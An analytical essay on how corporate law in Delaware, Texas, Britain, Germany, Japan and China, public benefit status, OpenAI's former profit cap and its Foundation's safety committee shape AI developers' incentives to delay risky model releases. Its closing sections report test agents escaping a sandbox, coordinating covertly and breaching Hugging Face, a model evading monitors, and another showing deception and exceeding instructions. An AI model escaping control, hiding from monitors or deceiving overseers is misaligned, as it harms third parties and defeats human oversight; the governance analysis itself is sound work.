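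Both states changed their law in 2025. Delaware's highest court upheld the state's new law, SB 21, in February 2026 (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!*, 2026). One of the law's two main parts protects deals in which directors or a controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) advise companies to have an informed committee of disinterested directors, or disinterested minority shareholders, approve such deals. This protection matters if a founder sells his private AI venture to a listed company he controls, but it does not affect ordinary decisions about releasing a model.

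The other part narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Both Boeing suits drew on records obtained through such inspections. A suit like the one against Blue Bell would still be possible, since the evidence in that case was the gaps in the minutes. But it is now harder to use emails to show that directors knew of a danger and kept quiet.

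Texas went much further with *S.B. No. 29*, which lets shareholders of a listed company hold a director liable only for a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Shareholders can no longer inspect most emails and text messages. A listed company may also bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%, though shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

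SpaceX, the owner of xAI, adopted the full 3% ownership threshold for suing. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, estimated the necessary stake at roughly $37 billion in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) used a higher valuation to estimate it at $45 billion and concluded that probably only Elon Musk owned enough to sue. SpaceX's bylaws also forbid shareholders to bring class actions, though Manesh doubts that every part of that ban will hold up in court.

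A federal challenge to Texas's ownership threshold for derivative suits has already failed. *Derivative Suits* (Dunshee, 2026) describes a ruling that a company could impose such a threshold even after a shareholder had sent a formal demand. In practice, xAI's leaders need not fear a derivative suit for rushing or delaying a model. Shareholders in Alphabet or Meta, both still Delaware companies, can sue with a single share if they can meet the standard of proof.

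### Britain

Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to the long term, employees, customers, suppliers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. Directors therefore have to consider the public, but as part of pursuing shareholders' benefit. They can easily defend delaying a model release, since the test is whether they honestly believed the delay would promote the company's success.

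Section 174 adds a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists it beside equivalents in Australia, Singapore, Canada and other countries, and argues that directors must identify the risks AI creates for their organisation and take reasonable steps against them. This duty covers risks to the public only to the extent that they could also harm the company.

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, tested both sections by suing the oil company's directors, arguing that their climate strategy exposed Shell to serious risk. The High Court refused to let the case proceed. The judge held that weighing climate risk against everything else was up to the directors, and found no universally accepted method for deciding how Shell should meet its targets. He also doubted that the charity was suing for the company's benefit, because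 its stake was so small.

A suit over a dangerous model would probably meet the same objections. Experts disagree about how to measure the danger, and a safety charity with a handful of shares would look much like ClientEarth. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds boards' decisions about adopting AI "pretty watertight" against claims that they failed to serve the company's best interests. It finds such claims hard to win under both Australia's test, which looks at the decision objectively, and Ireland's, which looks at what directors believed.

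Google DeepMind's core British company is even less likely to face a legal challenge. It is owned by the Alphabet group, so section 172 points its directors towards Alphabet's benefit, and there are no outside shareholders who could sue.

### Germany

German law gives managers the widest formal freedom to consider outsiders. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act makes the management board of a stock corporation (AG) responsible for running the company on its own authority. Most German lawyers read this as a duty to serve the interest of the enterprise, which combines the interests of shareholders, employees and the public. Shareholders cannot order the managers to release a model. Section 93 protects a business decision if the manager could reasonably believe, on adequate information, that it benefited the company.

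German law is also tougher on careless managers. Under section 93, a manager who is sued must prove that they took proper care, whereas in Delaware the shareholder must prove that the manager did not. Section 91 requires the board to run a system that detects threats to the company's survival early. Managers must also make sure the company obeys the law, so a serious breach of the EU's AI Act could lead to a claim against them personally.

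A partial precedent is a 2013 case in which a Munich court ordered a former finance chief of Siemens, the engineering company, to pay the company €15 million for failing to ensure it had an adequate system for preventing bribery. Liability did not require bad faith. If a company insures its managers, section 93 makes them bear at least 10% of any loss, up to a limit of at least one and a half times their fixed yearly pay. At Boeing, by contrast, insurers paid the settlement.

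Enforcement is weak because the supervisory board normally decides whether to sue, and a suit may expose its own failure to supervise. Shareholders rarely bring derivative suits. A German start-up would probably be a GmbH, which section 76 does not cover and whose shareholders can give its managers binding instructions.

### Japan and the Fukushima suit

In Japan, a single shareholder can sue directors by paying a fixed court fee of ¥13,000 (less than $100), however large the claim. Directors owe the company care and loyalty under the Companies Act, and large companies must set up internal controls. Courts generally leave a business decision alone unless the process or the result was markedly unreasonable, which would protect most decisions to delay a release.

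Under the Corporate Governance Code, listed companies should cooperate with employees, customers and local communities. A company may depart from the code if it explains why, and a breach does not itself give those groups a right to sue. A 2021 revision added more on sustainability. In late 2025 the financial regulator began another revision, planned for 2026, with more attention to how companies invest their cash. The code does not apply to Sakana AI, which is a private company.

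Japan also has the best-known court case on whether directors must act on an uncertain warning of disaster. In 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Shareholders argued that the company's leaders had ignored research and could have prevented the meltdown, for example by putting emergency power on higher ground. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, about $92 billion. Taipei Times (2025) reported that this was thought to be the largest award ever in a Japanese civil suit.

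The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. The main dispute was over a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risk, which indicated a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The judges found that the disaster had not been foreseeable. They held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had cleared two of the same men of manslaughter, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *News Watch*.

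The shareholders appealed, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, and no Supreme Court ruling in the civil case has been reported. If the High Court's reasoning stands, directors of a Japanese AI company could probably disregard a forecast like Paul Christiano's. A test in which their own model escaped its controls would be much closer to pressing data.

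Even the 2022 award could not have deterred anyone in proportion to the harm, because no individual has ¥13 trillion. Suppose a director has $50 million and a rushed release raises the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Even if a court were certain to take everything after a disaster, the release would add only $100,000 to the director's expected loss, less than many large American companies pay an outside director in a year.

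### China

Under Article 20 of China's Company Law, in force since July 2024, a company should fully consider the interests of employees, consumers and other stakeholders, as well as the environment and the public interest. The article also encourages companies to publish social responsibility reports. It applies to companies rather than directors and sets no penalty. Directors owe their duties of loyalty and diligence to the company, so a shareholder seems unlikely to win a case over a delayed or rushed release on Article 20 alone.

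It does not even apply to the parent companies of MiniMax and Alibaba, which come under Cayman law. Officials can influence every Chinese developer in other ways, and founders probably worry about that influence far more than about a lawsuit.

Article 191 of the same law may matter more, because it makes directors and senior managers personally liable to others they harm in the course of their work, if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Japan has a similar rule in article 429 of its Companies Act, used most often by creditors of failed companies. Although neither rule is mainly about stakeholders, both let an injured outsider sue a director, which article 20, section 172 and Germany's "interest of the enterprise" standard do not. How courts would apply these two rules to harm from an AI model is unknown.

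### Does stakeholder law make companies safer?

Stakeholder law requires or allows directors to consider people other than shareholders. Supporters hope that boards with such duties will take more care. The legal texts give limited support to this hope, since directors need only consider the public's interests and may then decide against them. The people they are supposed to consider usually cannot sue.

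Some evidence comes from the more than thirty American states that have passed laws letting directors weigh stakeholders' interests. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied over a hundred private equity acquisitions of companies covered by these laws. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders and for themselves but, despite this permission, obtained very little for employees or communities. Selling a company is different from releasing a model, however, and directors about to leave have less reason to care what happens next.

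Stakeholder duties did not stop Volkswagen, a German company with employees on its supervisory board, from cheating on emissions tests for years. The scandal shows that a company whose directors owe a duty to the whole enterprise can still deliberately harm the public. One scandal can't show that German companies behave worse than others, and Boeing's record under Delaware law is hardly better.

Permission to consider stakeholders can also favour speed. Customers want better models, employees may hold shares that rise after a successful launch, and a government may want its companies ahead of foreign rivals. A director who wants to release a model early can cite all of these interests.

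The best argument for stakeholder law is that it gives directors explicit permission to consider public safety when investors press for speed. A director who receives an angry letter from a large shareholder will ask a lawyer what the law requires. In Germany the lawyer can answer that public safety is a legitimate reason in itself, while in Delaware the board of an ordinary corporation needs to connect safety to long-term value. This difference matters to a cautious director because it lowers B, though the business judgment rule makes the difference smaller than the wording suggests.

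But investors can also influence directors without suing. Shareholders of a British company can remove a director by a simple majority vote, whatever section 172 allows the director to consider. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had as much legal freedom as any to put other interests ahead of profit, since they then served a charity's mission and owed investors no duty to maximise returns. Yet they could not prevent Sam Altman's return after dismissing him. Some investors reportedly looked into suing, but Altman was reinstated without a lawsuit.

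## Public benefit corporations and profit caps

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so they need not justify a costly delay as good for shareholders. Delaware created this corporate form on 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo. OpenAI previously capped investors' returns, a more radical measure, but dropped the cap in October 2025.

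### The Delaware statute

A PBC follows ordinary Delaware company law except where a few short sections, which Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out, add to it.

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Lowering the chance of an AI disaster therefore qualifies. Anthropic's charter commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could also cite this wording to justify releasing a useful model faster, since people would benefit from it sooner.

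Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter, but it sets no weights for them. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied a model's test results could meet that standard by delaying its release at a cost of $1 billion, or by releasing it even though most safety researchers would oppose the release.

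Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a chief executive whose shares would gain value from a launch can still count as disinterested. Without such a conflict, a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith, so the company can excuse the director from paying damages for it. A developer could write a stricter rule into its charter.

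Section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information on progress against those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The company doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it. Two years can pass between reports, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

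Under section 367, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's flotation therefore made suing much easier, since about 24,100 shares would be enough at the offering price of $83. OpenAI is still private, so the 2% threshold applies. That was about $10 billion of shares in October 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Very few investors own that much, and most of those who do invested for the return.

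Section 365 also rules out any duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. Someone injured by a model could sue under ordinary liability law, but not on the ground that the board struck the wrong balance. No regulator enforces the balance either. The attorneys general who set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring drew their power from charity law, because a charity controls the company. No Delaware court appears to have ruled against a board for balancing badly. The ownership threshold covers only suits about the balance, so a shareholder alleging a failure of oversight needs only one share.

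A PBC can also stop being one. Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the holders of two-thirds of the voting shares to approve a company's becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one. Delaware repealed those rules in 2020. Under the ordinary rule for charter amendments, which now applies, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

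PBC status therefore lowers B, the personal loss from waiting, for directors who already care about outsiders, but other directors can act as they did before.

### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year, under Nevada's version of the law.

- **9 March 2023.** Musk's company formed in Nevada as X.AI Corp., with ordinary for-profit articles, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal.
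- **April 2023.** It amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The printout, made on the evening of 14 April, lists only the formation papers, so the amendment probably reached the register later that month.
- **Late November 2023.** A further Nevada filing showed the benefit status, and The Information reported it.
- **May 2024.** The company amended its charter again and ended the status, without announcing it.
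- **November 2024.** It joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission, and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation. It did so again in May 2025.
- **August 2025.** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, made the change public.

Nevada's rule for giving up benefit corporation status is stricter than Delaware's. Under *Benefit Corporations* in the Nevada Revised Statutes, two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must approve the change, including classes that normally have no vote. A Nevada benefit corporation must also send shareholders an annual report and post it online. If xAI's financial year followed the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, just before it gave up the status.

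None of this made it hard for xAI to give up its public benefit status, and the public did not learn of the change for fifteen months. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still counted xAI among the AI companies with that status. So did *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a paper from that spring by two law professors, which also noted that Musk was the company's only director. Nevada allows a director to sue over a neglected public benefit, but Musk was also running the company.

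xAI closed a $6 billion funding round in the month it dropped the status, though nothing public shows that investors asked for the change. Nor did its conduct visibly alter. As a benefit corporation it had released its first Grok model within months of its public launch, and two more in the spring of 2024. The company has since taken the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reports.

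A private company controlled by one man is an extreme test. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust would both complicate an exit, but that protection comes from who holds the votes, and the benefit statute adds very little to it.

### OpenAI's profit cap

A profit cap limits how much investors can earn from a company. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million. OpenAI expected to create far more value than it would owe investors and employees.

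The cap was meant to reduce investors' incentive to gamble. Suppose a fast strategy has a 10% chance of returning 500 times the investors' stake and otherwise returns nothing, while a safe strategy is certain to return 30 times. Without a cap, the fast strategy has an expected return of 0.1 × 500 = 50 times the stake, so investors prefer it. A 100-times cap lowers that to 0.1 × 100 = 10, so they prefer the safe strategy. Any cap below 300 times would have the same effect.

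Money above the cap still goes to someone, so the table shows each party's expected payout as a multiple of the original stake. The last two rows use the ownership split in place since October 2025, when the Foundation received 26%.

| Who is paid | Fast strategy | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, no cap | 50 | 30 |
| Investors, 100-times cap | 10 | 30 |
| Nonprofit, under that cap | 40 | 0 |
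| Other shareholders, with 74% | 37 | 22.2 |
| OpenAI Foundation, with 26% | 13 | 7.8 |

The nonprofit controlled the company and, under the cap, also had the strongest financial reason to gamble, so the design relied on its board caring about more than money. OpenAI's 2019 rules supported this by letting only a minority of the board hold a financial stake and barring those members from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Delaware's PBC statute has no such restrictions.

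For smaller sums, the cap made the controlling nonprofit more patient. Until investors reached their limits, the nonprofit had roughly no share in an extra dollar of profit, so its f in the inequality was close to zero and it would have been willing to wait for almost any μ. Once all investors had reached their limits, its share would have been 100%. With a flat 26% share, it faces the threshold of 0.13 calculated earlier.

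In practice, the cap rarely mattered. It affects a decision only if the hoped-for return exceeds it. A 50% chance of earning 80 times the stake has an expected return of 40 times, which beats the safe strategy, and a cap of 100 times doesn't reduce it. OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a year, so it had no profits to distribute. If the first investors bought in at a $3 billion valuation, the company had to be worth $300 billion before their stakes reached the cap even on paper, and somewhat more after new shares diluted them. OpenAI reached a $300 billion valuation in 2025, the year it dropped the cap.

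The terms had also been changing. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, and that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not in the first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected the public statements, found that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor and that Altman described the multiple as "single digits" in 2021. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 passes 350 after seven years, and investors in the example would prefer the gamble again. Outsiders could not check any of this, and the Future of Life Institute called the size of the cap "not transparent".

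OpenAI removed the cap to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning the capped company into a PBC, which its leaders said was necessary to secure more investment. SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Altman also told employees that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but made less sense with many strong competitors. Investors could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI, so a company that kept its cap would have had to offer them something else.

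OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary equity, and the Foundation receives additional shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Compared with the old profit cap, the new structure will give the Foundation far less if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped in 2019. The Foundation will get more if the company does only fairly well, because investors would have taken most of the money under the cap.

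### Whether the form changes conduct

Research on PBCs mostly finds that the label does little by itself. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most important listed PBCs and found most of the purpose statements too vague to bind anyone. J. Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations in other states and found that fewer than a tenth had produced the reports the law required. Davidoff Solomon, Michael Dorff and James Hicks found that conventional venture capitalists were investing in PBCs in significant numbers, which suggests they did not expect to lose much money by doing so.

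Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures produce many shortcomings. They propose amending company law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. Boeing's safety committee kept directors informed but did not end serious defects, which suggests that the requirement would have limited benefits.

So few AI companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs) that it is difficult to compare their safety records with those of other companies. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, counted four nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 American generative AI start-ups. Founders who choose the PBC form probably cared about safety already, so a PBC's good safety record may be due to its founders rather than its legal form.

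In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Maroussia Lévesque offers an explanation of why legal form matters so little. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all start from the idea that AI is too important to leave to commercial incentives. But training frontier models takes so much capital that each must keep raising it, which she argues pulls them all towards profit. Her clearest example is OpenAI, which went from nonprofit to capped-profit company to PBC.

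Events in 2026 fit her argument fairly well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the Future of Life Institute's July grades. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, though Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs. OpenAI got a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation.

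The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with a C+. The graders attributed its lead partly to governance commitments "reflected in its Public Benefit Corporation structure". If graders award marks for the structure, Anthropic's lead cannot show that the structure works, so it does not answer Lévesque.

OpenAI's restructuring provides a better reply. The December 2024 plan would have removed both the nonprofit's control of the company and the profit cap. Former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control. Altman conceded that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". Investors got rid of the cap but not the nonprofit's control, even though the pressure for capital was as strong as Lévesque describes. Unlike at xAI,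 public officials had the power to object. A company's legal form can withstand pressure from investors when someone outside the company can enforce it, but the PBC statute does not provide for outside enforcement.

### Comparable forms in Britain, Germany and Japan

Since 2005, Britain has had the community interest company, whose obligations are enforced by an outside regulator. The company must satisfy the regulator that a reasonable person would think its activities benefit the community. It can pay private shareholders no more than 35% of its distributable profits in dividends. An "asset lock" requires the rest of its wealth to stay in the company or go to similar bodies, even if the company closes. The regulator can investigate, replace directors, and sue in the company's name.

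In Germany, academics and entrepreneurs have campaigned for a similar legal form, the company with locked assets (*Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*). Its owners would have votes but no claim on its profits or accumulated wealth, and they would pass control to successors without selling it for a gain. The coalition government formed in 2025 promised to introduce this legal form.

| Form | Limit on owners' profit | Who can enforce the purpose | How owners can leave |
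|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | None | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of shares if listed | Majority of outstanding voting shares |
| Nevada benefit corporation | None | Shareholders with 2%, directors, the company | Two-thirds of every share class |
| British community interest company | 35% of distributable profits | Public regulator | Cannot become an ordinary company again |
| German locked-asset company (proposed) | No profit distributions | Supervisory association, in the campaigners' draft | Permanent lock |

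A controller under the German proposal would have an f of zero, like the nonprofit under OpenAI's cap while investors were still below their limits. The controller would lose no money by delaying a model, but one who badly wanted to beat a rival would still have a reason to hurry. A company using either European form would also struggle to raise the capital that frontier training needs, because its shares could not grow much in value. OpenAI gave up a far looser limit to make raising capital easier.

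In 2022, Japan's government discussed a new type of company for private businesses with a public purpose, as part of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's "new form of capitalism", but did not create one. A Japanese company can still write a purpose into its articles, as the drug maker Eisai did in 2005 with a commitment to patients. Removing it takes two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. The British, German and Japanese developers are all ordinary companies.

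## How the OpenAI Foundation can stop a release

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on conditions that kept its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

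### Power over the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of share, Class N. As long as it does, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can dismiss them too. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, merge with another company, or create new kinds of share that vote on directors.

Other shareholders can push back only by voting to remove directors. A two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also do this, though for no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had petitioned the attorneys general over the restructuring. The Foundation's 26% stake makes such a vote hard to win. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the other holders have 74% of the votes and would need nine-tenths of those to reach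 two-thirds. They couldn't do it without Microsoft, whose stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily, because the memorandum leaves the decision to its board. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, and it would have those 21 days to prepare a lawsuit.

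### The mission-only rule

On most matters, OpenAI's directors balance profit against other interests, as the directors of any PBC do. On safety and security, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity.

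This rule sets f to zero in the inequality for delay, which removes the lost profit. A director who obeys the rule should therefore delay whenever the harm avoided, weighted by μ, exceeds the personal cost B. A director can still vote for release under the mission if they sincerely believe that people will benefit from having the model sooner, or that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead.

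The rule names the company's directors and the members of the Foundation's safety committee. It does not mention managers, who make most of the decisions about testing and security. Sam Altman is both a director and the chief executive, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to him when he acts as chief executive.

The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with any careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. A company that meant to keep this promise would have very low "enmity" in the race model, because it would not mind a safe rival winning. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding on the company.

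### The committee and the ordinary decision

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory group with four members (OpenAI, 2024). One was Altman, so the chief executive helped to oversee his own decisions. That September, the SSC became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

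The memorandum keeps the SSC inside the Foundation. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its members. A contract gives the committee what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

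Those thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, before the restructuring. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Management still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the SSC oversees those decisions.

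| Who | Power over a release | Basis | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Management |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Makes the ordinary decision | Preparedness Framework | SSC |
| SSC | Can demand precautions or halt a release | Foundation board resolution, contract with the company, memorandum | Foundation's board, by changing the committee's authority after notice to California |
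| Foundation's board | Appoints and dismisses the company's directors | Class N shares | Attorneys general, through the courts |

A model is released unless the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) intervenes, and the committee depends on management for most of what it knows. The quality of the advice that reaches management therefore matters too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

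In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's SB 53 and with European rules. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that the newer document is weaker because it largely covers models released to outsiders and contains no promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework by up to $1 million per violation. If only the newer document counts as that framework, OpenAI could break a promise found only in the older one without breaching the statute.

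### Dismissing the chief executive, November 2023

The charity's board has used its strongest power once, under the old structure, when four of its six members dismissed Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts that the board announced he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation.

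Altman returned within days. The board couldn't make employees stay, and a company without its researchers would have been worth little to the mission or to anyone else. The 2025 terms don't change that. Employees' shares no longer have a profit cap, so employees may now have even more to lose from a leadership dispute.

When the SSC halts a model, nobody loses a job, the shares keep most of their value, and the company can release a better version later. B is therefore far lower for a committee that delays a model than for a board that sacks a popular chief executive. The SSC's power may be more useful than the Foundation's power over directors because using it upsets so few people.

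### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models". It also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back.

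Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the SSC reviews models before release and that its questions can delay them. He knows more about the committee than anyone else, but OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that its charity no longer mattered, so it benefited from evidence of an active committee. Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. His description would fit both a week's delay for missing paperwork and a three-month delay over a dangerous ability.

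The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may ask only for delays that management can easily accept. A long delay to a profitable model that management wanted to release would be a real test, but no such case is public.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Two months after Kolter's testimony, OpenAI models that had not reached the release stage caused serious harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

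OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

- **May.** Agents working in separate sandboxes were leaving messages for each other on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI saw this but did not grasp its significance.
- **27 June.** Staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test, and advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.
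- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Only afterwards did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, about a week after the attack.
- **21 July.** OpenAI made its part in the attack public.

According to Fortune (2026), the two models that took part were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

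OpenAI has not said whether the SSC knew about any of the earlier warnings, only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The SSC had the authority to intervene in June, because it oversees the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can demand precautions short of halting a release. But it could act only on what managers told it, and managers have a less obvious reason to consult it about a test that staff consider under control than about a release.

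If nobody told the SSC, its legal freedom to ignore profit made no difference, because it did not know of any danger to weigh. Blue Bell's directors were in a similar position when the ice-cream maker's managers did not pass on worrying test results. If someone did tell the SSC and it let the tests continue, its judgement was at fault. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose which of these happened.

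### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI was already preparing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced more safeguards, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough for it not to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a rare public figure for safety spending.

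On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to define safeguards for the Critical level before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for not doing so, which left it improvising Astra's safeguards when it needed them. A committee that can halt a release even when the thresholds allow it is most useful when the company's own rules are incomplete, as they were here.

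A director thinking only of the mission could reasonably have voted either way on releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. The overview does not mention the SSC, and the committee has not published its own view.

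### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

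All the evidence suggests that management made this decision. Jain, a company executive, gave the reasons, and the Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to management. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention the SSC. The committee may have privately asked for a delay, or managers may have shelved the model because they expected the committee to refuse it. No public evidence supports either possibility, so shelving the model doesn't count as a use of the Foundation's veto.

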